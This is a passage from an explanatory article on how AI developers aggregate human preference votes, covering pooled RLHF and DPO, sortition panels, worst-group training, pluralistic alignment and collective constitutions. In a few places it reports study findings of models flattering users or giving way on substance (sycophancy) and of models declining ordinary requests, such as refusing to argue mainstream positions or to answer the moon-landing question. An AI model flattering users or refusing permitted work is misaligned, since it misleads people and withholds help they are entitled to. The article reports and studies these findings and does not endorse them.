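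The preferred summary also changes at a different weight under each objective. If groups 1 and 2 stay equal in size, pooled votes favour the medium summary once group 3 has more than 32% of the weight, while average reward favours it only above 50%. A developer who chose the weights based on average reward could therefore get the wrong result from ordinary training.

The winner of a pooled vote can also depend on which answers raters saw. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two groups disagree about answers 1 and 2, and the average reward favours answer 2. Raising the share of a third answer in the comparisons from 2% to 4% makes answer 1 the winner under DPO. This would happen even with unlimited votes, because a Borda count scores each answer against the alternatives in the data.

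Shirali and colleagues found the same problem in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. They estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The third of the four options won the Borda count, although no group liked it best, while "not at all likely" had the highest average reward. A moderate change in how often each option appeared as an alternative changed the Borda winner. Shirali and colleagues chose this question as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

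*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the loss by a method's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and η is how reliably people vote for the answer they value more. When η is large, no method that sees one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below about η/2. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards a maximal lottery, achieves that limit. RLHF without a penalty for drifting from the starting model has a distortion of at least about η, and with the penalty it can do exponentially worse than Nash learning. If the compared pairs are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit. These are worst cases, and ordinary losses may be much smaller. They are also averages over everybody, which can hide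 a large loss in one group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) studies distortion for separate groups.

No choice of weights can recover average rewards from anonymous votes, because different strengths of preference can produce the same vote totals. But a little information about the raters helps, and Shirali and colleagues designed a correction to DPO that needs only a second comparison from each rater. They also found a version of DPO that correctly optimizes the average reward when the developer has every group's vote on every pair, but it learns only from pairs on which all the groups agree. They proved that no version can use the other pairs and still be guaranteed to optimize the average reward. A developer who wants to use all the votes has to train a separate reward model for each group and then average the rewards, which takes more computation.

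### A training panel drawn by lot

The fullest test of demographic weights in training is in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, by Suvadip Sana, Jinzhou Wu and Martin Wells of Cornell University. Their approach, Democratic Preference Optimization, is based on sortition, which is choosing the members of a citizens' assembly by lot.

One study used votes from the 1,394 PRISM participants who had rated model answers, and took American adults as the target population. It set quotas for age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. Each category's share of the panel had to be within 10% of its share of the target population, so a category containing 20% of adults had to make up between 18% and 22% of the panel. The largest panel that met all the quotas had 145 people.

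Many different panels of 145 satisfy the quotas. An algorithm called LEXIMIN assigns each one a probability, chosen so that the person least likely to be selected has the best possible chance, then the person next least likely, and so on. People with the same recorded attributes have the same chance of selection. Sana and colleagues used this lottery in two ways:

- They drew one panel and trained a model only on its members' votes, giving each member equal weight.
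- They trained another model on everyone's votes and weighted each person by their chance of selection.

They compared these with a model trained on all the votes without weights, a model trained on PRISM's census-matched American sample, and the starting model before DPO training. The starting model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and each trained version went through 3,538 rounds of DPO updates.

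Sana and colleagues scored the models using 75 principles for AI behaviour that a separate panel of about 1,000 Americans had written and voted on. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, and all five models answered all 3,000. GPT-5.2 then ranked the five answers to each question from best to worst five times, with the answers in a new random order each time.

| Training votes | Raters | Pairs of answers | Average uses of each pair | Wins against the other four models |
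|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel drawn by lot | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 61.5% |
| PRISM's American sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 53.0% |
| Everyone, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 50.1% |
| Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 48.2% |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 37.2% |

The panel's model beat the unweighted model in 61.8% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 60.2% to 63.4%), while the weighted model beat the unweighted model in only 52.0% (50.6% to 53.4%). The five models finished in the same order when Sana and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The weighted model's lead over the unweighted one was about twice as large at 8 billion parameters as at 1 billion.

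### Why the panel's model did better

Sana and colleagues conclude that demographic representation improves training. Their own proof makes it hard to credit representation with most of the panel's lead. If person i has a chance π_i of selection, the average training loss over all possible panels is

(1/145) × sum over raters of π_i × (average loss on rater i's comparisons)

This is exactly the loss for the weighted model. Every possible panel meets the quotas, so the weighted pool meets them too. Yet weighting gained two percentage points over an even split, while the panel gained nearly twelve. A shortage of raters doesn't explain the gap either. No rater's chance of selection can exceed 1, so the weighted model's effective sample size is at least 145 raters, the size of the panel.

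Even the two-point gain may not be due to demographics, because the experiment also changed how much influence people gained by supplying more pairs. In the unweighted model, every pair counted equally, so people who supplied more pairs had more influence. In the weighted model, each person's votes counted in proportion to their chance of selection, however many pairs they had supplied.

Repetition could explain some of the rest. All the trained models had the same number of updates, so the model trained on the panel's votes went over each pair about 20 times, compared with twice for the full-pool models. Models that repeated their data more often ranked higher. Sana and colleagues noticed that training on fewer votes changed the model's parameters more, so they retrained the panel's model with 2,200 updates to match the amount of change in the full-pool models. Its lead over the unweighted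 model shrank by only about 6%. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, but the retrained model still went over each pair about 12 times. All the versions began from a model that had not yet learned to chat, so extra repetition may have taught some of them to give tidier answers.

A different panel of 145 people might, by chance, have produced a better or worse model. The confidence intervals cover variation in the test rankings, but not in the choice of panel or the training run. A model trained on 145 people chosen at random without quotas would separate the effect of representation from the effect of using a small group, but the experiment didn't include one.

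The panel's quotas matched it to Americans on age, religion and other attributes but didn't require anyone to be American. Only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States, and 27 were in Britain. The model trained on data from 230 Americans lost to the panel's model in 57.6% of comparisons, even though the scoring principles came from Americans. If closeness to American opinion had driven the results, the model trained on the American sample should have had an advantage.

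Sana and colleagues also suggest that the panel did so much better than weighting because LEXIMIN protects people with rare combinations of attributes and treats similar people equally. But both properties also hold for the weighted pool, so neither explains the difference.

GPT-5.2 was the only judge. Its five rankings of the same answers agreed well with each other, which shows that it was consistent but not that Americans would agree with it. It preferred the longer answer in 53.7% of comparisons, too small a bias to explain the main result. A much stronger test would be to train on several panels and several random groups of the same size, and have people judge the answers.

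### Rater groups compared with technical choices

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, an AAAI-26 conference study by Ali, Zhao and colleagues, measured the effects of both who the raters are and how developers process their ratings. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities, giving 27,375 ratings in all. Everyone rated answers from the same collection about gender, so differences in what people choose to ask can't explain the results.

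Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than white participants did, and conservatives rated them about 27% higher than liberals did. Ali and colleagues then trained seven models on each group's ratings separately, using equal numbers of ratings, and had GPT-4o mini score the results. The table gives the average differences between trained models, all in favour of the first option listed.

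| Comparison | Quality scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings or men's | Less toxicity | 0.035 |
| Liberals' ratings or conservatives' | More emotional awareness | 0.049 |
| White people's ratings or Black people's | More emotional awareness | 0.046 |
| Five-point scale or two-point scale | Less toxicity | 0.044 |
| All ratings kept or majority vote | Less toxicity | 0.084 |
| DPO or a rival training method | Less toxicity | 0.139 |
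| DPO or a rival training method | More emotional awareness | 0.055 |

The other method was group relative policy optimisation, in which "group" means a set of answers, not people. Changing the training method or the treatment of disagreement affected toxicity far more than switching between women's and men's ratings did. For emotional awareness, the choice of raters mattered about as much as the training method.

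These comparisons move all the weight from one group to another, which is the largest change demographic weights can make. If the effect is roughly proportional, raising women's share of the ratings from 50% to 60% would reduce toxicity by only about 0.0035. That may be why the weighted model in the sortition experiment gained so little. The result might differ on a subject that divides groups more sharply, such as religion.

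Majority voting may have done worse because it discards information about how far people disagree. It also leaves fewer ratings to train on, but that can't fully explain the result. Averaging each answer's ratings also leaves one label per answer, yet it reduced toxicity by 0.229, nearly as much as keeping every rating (0.242) and more than majority voting (0.158). When Ali and colleagues kept only the answers on which all raters agreed, the reduction fell to 0.039, but little data was left because raters disagreed on 85% of the answers.

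Ali and colleagues describe the models trained on women's, liberals' and white people's ratings as safer or more emotionally aware. That description is based on scores from GPT-4o mini, whose judgments matched those of human experts 85% of the time. Black participants saw more emotional awareness in the same answers, so a model trained on their ratings might score better if Black participants judged it.

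### Training for the worst-served group

Developers can also apply a worst-group rule during training. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed an early version, MaxMin-RLHF, in 2024. It estimates a separate reward for each group of raters and trains the model to raise the average reward of the group where it is lowest.

Group robust preference optimisation, which Ramesh and colleagues introduced the same year, applies a similar idea without separate reward models. During training, it shifts weight towards the groups with the highest losses. In a simple version, each group's weight is multiplied by exp(s × loss), where s sets how fast the weights change, and the weights are then rescaled to sum to 1. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.60 and 0.70, one step with s = 1 changes their weights to about 0.475 and 0.525. This repeats as the losses change, so a group that is hard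 to fit may end up with far more weight than its share of the population.

A group can have a high loss because its votes had little influence on the model, or because its members disagree with each other. Extra weight helps in the first case but can't help much in the second, since no single model can match votes that split evenly.

Comparing rewards between groups is also difficult. Suppose group 1 gives answer X a reward of 3 and answer Y a reward of 1, while group 2 gives X a reward of 0 and Y a reward of 2. A worst-group rule picks the answer whose lowest reward from any group is highest. Here that is Y, because its lowest reward is 1 and X's is 0. Adding 5 to both of group 2's rewards would not change its votes, which depend only on differences between rewards. But the lowest reward would then be 3 for X and 1 for Y, so the rule would pick X. Shirali and colleagues prove that a rule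 has to use a weighted sum of the groups' rewards to avoid this kind of ambiguity. A developer can still use a worst-group rule by measuring each group's gain from an agreed starting point, such as the model before training, but someone has to choose that starting point and a common scale.

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, AAAI 2026) estimates small groups' rewards using features that all the groups share. As with partial pooling, a small group's estimate can then draw on other groups' votes, which is meant to make it more reliable.

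### Choosing whose votes to collect

Developers who can't afford enough human votes sometimes use an AI model to predict how people would vote. The predictions are more accurate for some people than for others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition, a method for deciding whose real votes to collect.

The method scores how accurately the training data represent each person, from 0 to 1. It then estimates the value of collecting one more vote from person i as roughly

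(expected error removed) × w_i × (u_i + 0.5)^(ρ - 1)

where w_i is the person's weight, u_i is their current accuracy score, and a lower ρ gives more priority to people the data represent badly. With ρ = 1, only the error and the weight count. With ρ = -5, correcting the same error is worth 59% more for someone with a score of 0.75 than for someone with 0.85. The method repeatedly picks the most valuable vote and updates that person's score.

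In their main experiment, Ding and colleagues tested this on a dataset of simulated people with written profiles and artificial preferences. They chose 10% of the profiles at random as a priority group. With ρ = 1, doubling this group's weight gave it more than a third of the collected votes and raised its accuracy score by 9 to 10 percentage points. Lowering ρ to -5 reduced that gain to about 4 points and spread the votes more widely.

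They then trained models with DPO, using real votes for 20% of the comparisons and AI predictions for the rest. This achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement from using real votes for every comparison. In a small test with 13 human raters, answers from these models ranked about as well as those from models trained entirely on real votes.

The weights barely affected the trained models. In the two regional datasets where Ding and colleagues varied them, each measure of accuracy changed by at most 0.13 percentage points, whereas using the new method instead of collecting votes at random gained at least 0.37 points. One likely reason is that the researchers picked the priority group at random. Its members had no particular preferences in common, so better data about them would improve predictions for everyone. Extra weight could have a larger effect for a real demographic group with distinctive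 preferences.

### Who gains and who loses from each rater's votes

Adding a rater to the pool may affect everyone who uses the model. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a model trained on pooled votes serves each person, on average, as well as a lottery that draws a rater at random for each request and answers as that rater would choose. Each rater's chance of being drawn is in proportion to how many votes they supplied on such requests, so rater weights in the training data become chances of deciding an answer. The proof assumes that people care about measurable features of an answer and that users make the same mix of requests as the training data contain. It also requires the model to pick each answer as often as its fitted scores predict. Training that favours high scores more strongly moves the model towards always giving the higher-scoring answer.

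Suppose three people have equal weight and always vote for the answer they prefer. Ana and Ben each value answer A 1 unit more than answer B, while Carol values B 3 units more than A. The model gives A two-thirds of the time. Compared with a coin toss between the answers, Ana and Ben each gain 1 × (2/3 - 1/2) = 0.17 units, and Carol loses 0.5. If Carol had not taken part, the model would always give A, so Ana and Ben would each gain 0.5 and Carol would lose 1.5. Carol's participation therefore reduces Ana's and Ben's gains by 0.33 units each and reduces her own loss by 1 unit, which leaves the group better off overall.

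The group would do better still if the model always gave B, because Carol's preference is stronger than the other two combined. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that developers can reach the best result for any chosen set of personal weights, but only if they can weight each rater separately for each type of request. If everyone has equal weight on every request, pooled training leads to a single result, and developers can't correct it by asking a different mix of questions.

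Their method can also set a minimum for how well the model must serve everyone. Meeting this minimum has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. The worst-group rule is the special case in which the minimum is as high as possible.

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied this to the votes of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. Under pooled RLHF, some people were worse off than if the model had picked answers at random. The same was true when the model maximised the average benefit. A floor protected them but reduced the average, mostly because of a small number of people whose preferences were hard to accommodate.

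The estimates of how much one person's participation affects another are rough. When Wojtowicz and colleagues split each person's votes in half and calculated the effects twice, the two sets of results had a correlation of only 0.39, so a developer could not safely use the estimates to decide which individuals to leave out. Averages over large demographic groups might be more reliable. The method allows a floor for a group as well as for a person, but Wojtowicz and colleagues tested it only on individuals.

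## What pluralistic alignment proposes in place of one winner

Only one model or answer wins a pooled vote, so changing the group weights can change the outcome completely. Pluralistic alignment tries to serve people with differing values without reducing their preferences to one average. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to do this. A model can present all the reasonable views, adopt a perspective that the user names, or give each answer about as often as people in a given population would. All three methods still require someone to decide whose views count.

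### One question, three kinds of answer

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* illustrates the three forms with a city that is considering more car-free streets. In its invented figures, 50% of people want to expand them broadly, 30% want to expand them with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access for cars. Suppose those figures come from two districts with equal weight:

| Answer | Inner district | Outer district | Equal weights | Inner 20%, outer 80% |
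|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand broadly | 70% | 30% | 50% | 38% |
| Expand with exemptions | 20% | 40% | 30% | 36% |
| Keep current access | 10% | 30% | 20% | 26% |

Under Overton pluralism, the model presents every reasonable answer. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas that a society finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. They leave the exact threshold open. If a developer sets it at 25%, the model omits the view that cars should keep their current access when the districts count equally, but includes it when the outer district has 80% of the weight. The developer could instead include any view that reaches 25% in at least one district. That would remove the weights, but the result would then depend on how the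 developer divides people into groups.

Under steerable pluralism, the user chooses the perspective. For example, a user might ask the model to prioritize access for people with limited mobility, and the model would answer accordingly. The user has in effect given one perspective all the weight. The developer still decides which perspectives the model may adopt and how it answers when the user doesn't name one.

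Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as the population does. If 100 people asked about the streets, it would recommend broad expansion to about 50 of them if the two districts had equal weight, and to about 38 if the outer district had 80% of the weight. The weights still determine which population the model matches, but there is no longer a point where a small change in them switches the answer for everyone. Moving 10% of the weight from one district to the other changes the share of people who are told "expand broadly" by four percentage points. A model that always gave the most popular answer would switch everyone's advice once the inner district's weight fell below one-sixth.

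Sorensen and colleagues recommend the distributional form for tasks like simulating a population or testing a survey before it goes out. It is less suited to personal advice because someone who asks twice could get opposite recommendations.

### How much of the range models present

Current models leave out much of what people think. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 60 questions with a representative sample of 1,208 people in the United States. They scored how fully each model's answers covered people's viewpoints, with a maximum of 1. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41, and DeepSeek V3 scored highest.

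A balanced tone doesn't guarantee broad coverage, because an answer can describe two familiar positions neutrally and still omit others that many people hold. When Jung and colleagues examined 2,316 answers about political and historical disputes on Arena, AI judges classed about 93% as neutral and open to several viewpoints. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) notes that in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' study, coverage was moderately lower where political neutrality was higher.

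Pooled votes may also do little to encourage balanced answers. Jung and colleagues found 81 untied comparisons between an answer that took a side and one that did not. The answer that took a side won 54% of them, too close to half to show a preference either way. Developers who want models to present several views may therefore have to train for that directly. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to do this. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, used separate models for different communities and another to summarise their answers.

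A model can present too many viewpoints by inventing some. Suppose people hold four views on a question and a model presents six, three of which match. The model covers 75% of people's views, but half of the views it presents have no support among them. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a test that draws on online debates, found that models overestimate how many viewpoints a discussion contains and misread passages where a writer concedes a point. AI judges could make the same mistakes when scoring other models, so their scores need checking against people's judgements.

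Presenting several sides can also create false balance, such as by giving a fringe theory the same space as the scientific consensus. Sorensen and colleagues reply that a question with a verifiable answer should get that answer, and that a model can state how much support each remaining view has. They add that current models struggle to express such degrees of certainty.

Sorensen and colleagues allow developers to exclude some views for safety, even if many people hold them. Doing so can protect people whom a popular view would hurt, but it also lets the developer overrule the public. *POW* (2025) found that most of the models it tested would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions. Most also failed to argue for positions combining free-market economics with social liberalism, which are ordinary views in many democracies. Developers could make such limits easier to challenge by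 publishing what they exclude and why.

### Steering a model to a group

A user can steer a model by describing a perspective in the prompt, or a developer can train a version for each group. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, using four small open models and 13 groups of Americans defined by party, gender, education, income or marital status. They turned Pew survey questions into conversational ones, then used 1,065 for training and 265 others for testing. A model matched a group on a question if it favoured the answer that the group's members chose most often.

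The table covers questions on which the groups' most common answers differed:

| Method | Matches the intended group | Matches another group |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| Group named in the prompt | 30.2% | 28.2% |
| Training on the group's preferred answers | 37.7% | 30.3% |
| DPO on preferred and rejected answers | 40.6% | 28.0% |

Naming the group barely helped. DPO helped much more, but the model still missed the group's most common answer on nearly 60% of these questions.

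Equal amounts of training data also benefited groups unequally. DPO improved the results for every group but widened the gap between the best- and worst-served groups on all five attributes, although the changes for education and income could be due to chance. The models already matched Democrats better than Republicans, and training roughly doubled that gap. Women started behind men, gained about three times as much and finished ahead. Letting users choose a perspective therefore doesn't mean the model will serve each perspective equally well.

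Steering can also turn a group into a stereotype. Zhao and colleagues train each version towards the group's most common answer, so it doesn't reflect disagreement within the group. A model steered to the outer district would recommend expansion with exemptions, even though 60% of the district's residents did not choose that option. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) tested steering reward models by describing a group in the prompt and found almost no significant effect. Most of the models matched the groups better without the description, and some associated stereotypes with particular groups more than with others.

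Defenders of steering can answer that these failures come from the method used, and that a developer can steer a model with real people's judgements instead of a label. Descriptions of people can also add variety. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) generated book reviews and found that giving models different personas covered more of the topics in human reviews than making the output more random. With personas, Gemini 2.5 covered 98% of the topics. But a varied set of reviews can resemble those of readers as a whole even if each persona poorly represents the people it describes.

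Training on a group's opinions can also affect unrelated answers. Zhao and colleagues measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, using prompts that gave no clue to the user's group. How sycophancy changed depended on which group's opinions the model was trained on. Some models became less flattering in style but more willing to give way to users on substance. Because the changes cancelled out, an overall average hid much of this.

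### Matching a population's answers

Researchers usually test distributional pluralism by comparing a model's answers with people's answers to a survey. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which studies public opinion in Asia, first applies the survey's demographic weights to the human answers and then measures how closely models match the result, so different weights would give the same model a different score.

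A good score can be misleading. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) asked the open model OLMo 3.1 32B to estimate how answers to the World Values Survey were distributed, then ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely their real answers matched the estimates. Mongolia came second, but its rank did not reflect any special insight into Mongolian opinion. Mongolians' answers happened to be spread almost evenly across the options, and a model with no information might also estimate an even spread.

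An accurate overall score can also hide large errors about individual groups. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* gives an example with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that reverses the two figures still correctly predicts 50% overall, but it is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group. Researchers can find such errors only by testing each group separately.

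*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) argues that existing inequalities shape people's opinions, so a faithful copy of those opinions may reproduce the inequalities. A developer can respond by excluding harmful answers or giving more weight to people that surveys tend to miss. Either choice may be reasonable, but the result is no longer a neutral copy of public opinion.

### Several reward scores instead of one

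Ordinary RLHF learns one reward function, which always ranks the same answer in a pair higher. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, learn several reward functions and give each a weight. They want the total weight of the functions that rank an answer higher to equal the share of raters who prefer it. If 55% of raters prefer A to B, functions with 55% of the total weight should rank A higher.

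Halpern and colleagues measure the error on each pair by squaring the difference between those two shares. A single score that picks A has an error of (1 - 0.55)², or about 0.20. Two scores could reduce the error to zero if the one weighted 0.55 picked A and the one weighted 0.45 picked the other answer. This is harder across thousands of pairs, because the same few scores have to match the votes on all of them. They prove that the number of scores needed is at most proportional to 1 divided by the average error a developer will accept, however many raters there are. Finding a perfect set is computationally intractable, assuming P ≠ NP, so they use an approximate method that fits one score to the vote shares, fits the next to the remaining errors, and readjusts all the weights after each addition.

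On four datasets, sets of two to four scores often had a lower error on new prompts than any single score. The gains levelled off at about six scores. These results show that the scores reproduce disagreement, but not that people would be happier with the resulting models. One of the four datasets used artificial ratings instead of human votes.

The method needs no demographic labels, but it still gives more weight to groups that cast more votes. Suppose A and B in the first invented vote were answers instead of models. Scores with 55% of the weight would prefer A on the raw votes, compared with 42.5% after reweighting by age. Reweighting would therefore change the answer to about one request in eight if the developer draws one score at random for each request, but it could change the answer for nearly everyone if the developer trains on a single score.

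A developer could also show users one answer from each score, or let users pick the score that suits them. But the scores may not correspond to real groups of people, because very different populations can produce identical pairwise votes, as the example with six models and two imaginary populations showed. For the same reason, the scores may match the votes on every pair and still misrepresent how many people would choose each answer from a list of three.

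Halpern and colleagues also show how to remove scores that differ unusually often from raters' judgments, with a limited loss of accuracy. This could exclude a score that favours abuse, but it could also remove one that reflects a harmless minority taste, because disagreement with most people is a poor test of whether a view would hurt anyone.

### Personal rewards and existing opinions

Personalisation goes further and gives each user a separate reward. Learning one from scratch would take far too many votes, so some methods learn a few basic scores from everybody and then estimate how much each person values them. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, writes a person's reward for an answer as a weighted sum:

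personal reward = w_1 × score_1 + w_2 × score_2 + ...

Suppose the scores measure detail and warmth. Answer X gets 2 for detail and 0 for warmth, while Y gets 1 and 2. Someone who weights detail at 1 and warmth at 0.2 gives X a reward of 2 and Y a reward of 1.4. Someone who weights detail at 0.5 and warmth at 1 gives X a reward of 1 and Y a reward of 2.5. Each person gets the answer they prefer without having to outvote the other. Freedman cites research in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate a new person's weights.

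The usual objection to personal models is that they will reinforce the opinions people already have. Tomašev and colleagues model this as a loop. At each step, the assistant's picture of the user moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user's current values, and the user's values move a fraction α of the way towards the assistant's picture. People also learn from their circumstances. If circumstances change steadily, and we leave out random changes and the influence of friends, the equations imply that the assistant multiplies the lag of a person's values behind their circumstances by 1 + α/λ, which doubles the lag when α equals λ.

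Tomašev and colleagues also describe a "trust trap". In their simulation, people use an assistant more when its picture of their values is accurate. That picture and the person's values can therefore stay close to each other while both drift away from what would serve the person well. An assistant that updates faster reduces the lag, but the size of the effect in real life is unknown because the simulation's parameters, α and λ, are assumptions.

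*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* gives more direct evidence that models narrow their answers to suit the user. It compared models' answers with points people made in online discussions, and the models covered fewer of those points when the user revealed a belief. A developer could personalise tone and level of detail while keeping the range of views fixed. Halpern and colleagues favour a small set of scores over a separate score for each person, partly to avoid echo chambers.

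### Juries that vote on each answer

Freedman uses personal rewards to build a simulated jury. A language model drafts several answers to a request, each juror's reward ranks them, and a voting rule picks which to send. Users still get a single answer, but each group's weight is visible as its number of seats on the jury. A developer can change these weights without retraining the language model, and an outsider can see how each juror voted.

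Freedman invented jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries to test the idea on people whose values differ greatly. Each juror had weights on six moral concerns, including equality, loyalty and respect for authority. Juries of 30 chose answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. Freedman drew each jury 200 times and applied four voting rules.

Juries from different centuries usually chose different answers. When all the jurors came from one century, the four voting rules produced the same most frequent winner in seven of nine cases. When each century had a third of the seats, they did so in only one of three. On gender equality and marriage, the two rules that rely on first choices selected the 16th-century jury's favourite, while Copeland's rule and the Borda count selected the 20th-century jury's. One likely reason is that the 16th-century jurors agreed with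 each other far more, so their first choices were less divided.

The result also depended on which jurors were drawn. Under one first-choice rule, the most frequent winner on marriage won only 41% of the 200 draws, so drawing another 30 jurors from the same centuries would often have changed the answer. A larger jury would reduce this problem. The experiment demonstrates how such a jury works, but Freedman chose the centuries' values by hand, so the results can't tell us how real people would vote.

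Freedman proposes replacing jurors over time so that the jury keeps up with changing values. If opinion moves by at most δ per period and the jury includes recruits from the last ω periods, the error from outdated jurors is at most (ω - 1) × δ/2. Keeping jurors longer makes the jury larger, so its decisions depend less on chance, but it also makes the jury more out of date.

### Leaderboards with weights set by the reader

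A leaderboard can also let its readers choose the weights. Jung and colleagues used Arena's votes to build one that sorts requests into 8 broad subjects, 53 narrower ones and 400 detailed topics. Readers select the topics they care about, give some double weight, and see the ranking change. They can also open the original requests behind each figure. Like a shortlist drawn from a robust lottery, this leaves the final choice of model to the reader.

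Jung and colleagues tested the design with ten people who had experience developing or evaluating AI models. In 45-minute sessions, each participant used it to choose one of ten models for a task, such as tutoring or customer service. One participant who had considered Claude Opus the best model found that Gemini Pro did better on the topics that mattered for the task. Another saw that Kimi had won every vote in a category of mathematics education, but dismissed the result because there were so few votes. A participant choosing a model for mathematics teaching removed the topics too advanced for the students.

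Participants said the detailed topics and examples helped them understand the rankings. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that they chose better models than they would have with an ordinary leaderboard. Jung and colleagues warn that people may choose weights that reflect narrow aims or their organisation's biases.

The readers' weights apply to topics, not to groups of voters. A hospital can give all the weight to health questions, but the votes still come from Arena visitors who asked about health, and those visitors may differ greatly from the hospital's patients.

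### Principles that every opinion group accepts

Some decisions have to apply to everyone who uses a model. The public can help make them by voting on general principles instead of individual answers. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried this in 2023. Their method builds on Constitutional AI, in which an AI system compares possible answers against a written set of principles, called a constitution, and developers use its judgements to train the model.

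For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population on age, gender, income and region. They screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals on Polis, an online discussion platform. Moderators removed duplicates and unusable proposals, leaving 275. Software then used participants' voting patterns to sort them into two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other.

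The researchers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, which multiplies together the share of each group that agrees:

group-aware consensus = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees)

Suppose the groups contain 80% and 20% of participants.

| Statement | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Pooled support | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 30% | 78% | 0.27 |
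| Y | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |

A pooled vote favours X, but group-aware consensus favours Y because the smaller group mostly rejects X.

In the real project, neither statement would have passed. Huang and colleagues took the highest-ranked statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off at a score of 0.723. A statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% agreement in each, and no statement could pass with less than 72.3% in either group. The median statement scored 0.70, so many of the statements had broad agreement.

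The formula doesn't include group size, so it gives groups equal weight and has the splitting problem that equal weights cause. If the software divided one group into two halves with identical opinions, the formula would multiply by that group's level of support twice. A statement with 86% support in every group scores 0.74 with two groups but 0.64 with three.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is still a kind of majority rule. Requiring agreement in both groups partly answers the objection, because it stops the larger group from outvoting the smaller one. But it doesn't give the same protection to a minority whose members are spread across both groups, which can happen because the opinion groups came from voting patterns and need not match any ethnic or religious group. Majorities can still choose to protect minorities. The public's constitution, for example,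 emphasized serving people with disabilities more than Anthropic's did.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did about equally well in language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists accept that the landing was real, while the other model declined to answer.

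The public's model also matched Americans' political opinions less closely, by two to three percentage points across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give a political opinion, in line with the public's preference for impartiality. Even people who help write a chatbot's rules may not want it to reflect their own opinions. Matching a population's answers is therefore a different goal from following the rules it chooses.

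Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how faithfully the model in their experiment followed its constitution. The public also did not vote on what the model should do when principles conflict. For example, if a chatbot is supposed to be both honest and kind, someone has to decide what it should say about a bad poem, and the experiment left that decision to the model.

### Where one answer is still necessary

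Most people never tell a chatbot which perspective to take, so the default matters even when users can change it. The default might present several views, but the developer must still choose which ones and in what order. Halpern and colleagues suggest neutral answers, or sometimes refusals, on highly sensitive questions, but they acknowledge that a seemingly neutral answer can contain a hidden bias.

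Other choices affect people besides the user, such as whether to help someone stalk a former partner. A city can use a model to explain every view on allowing cars on its streets, but it still has to decide whether to allow them. Personal settings can't resolve these cases, so developers and governments need shared rules and some way to choose them.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the company surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about the Model Spec, its shared rules for how its models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed some rules in response to the disagreements. A sample of 1,000 that matched the world's population would include only about 40 Americans, and too few people from most countries to estimate opinion there. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is investing in more public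 feedback of this kind. The company still decides which disagreements lead to a change.
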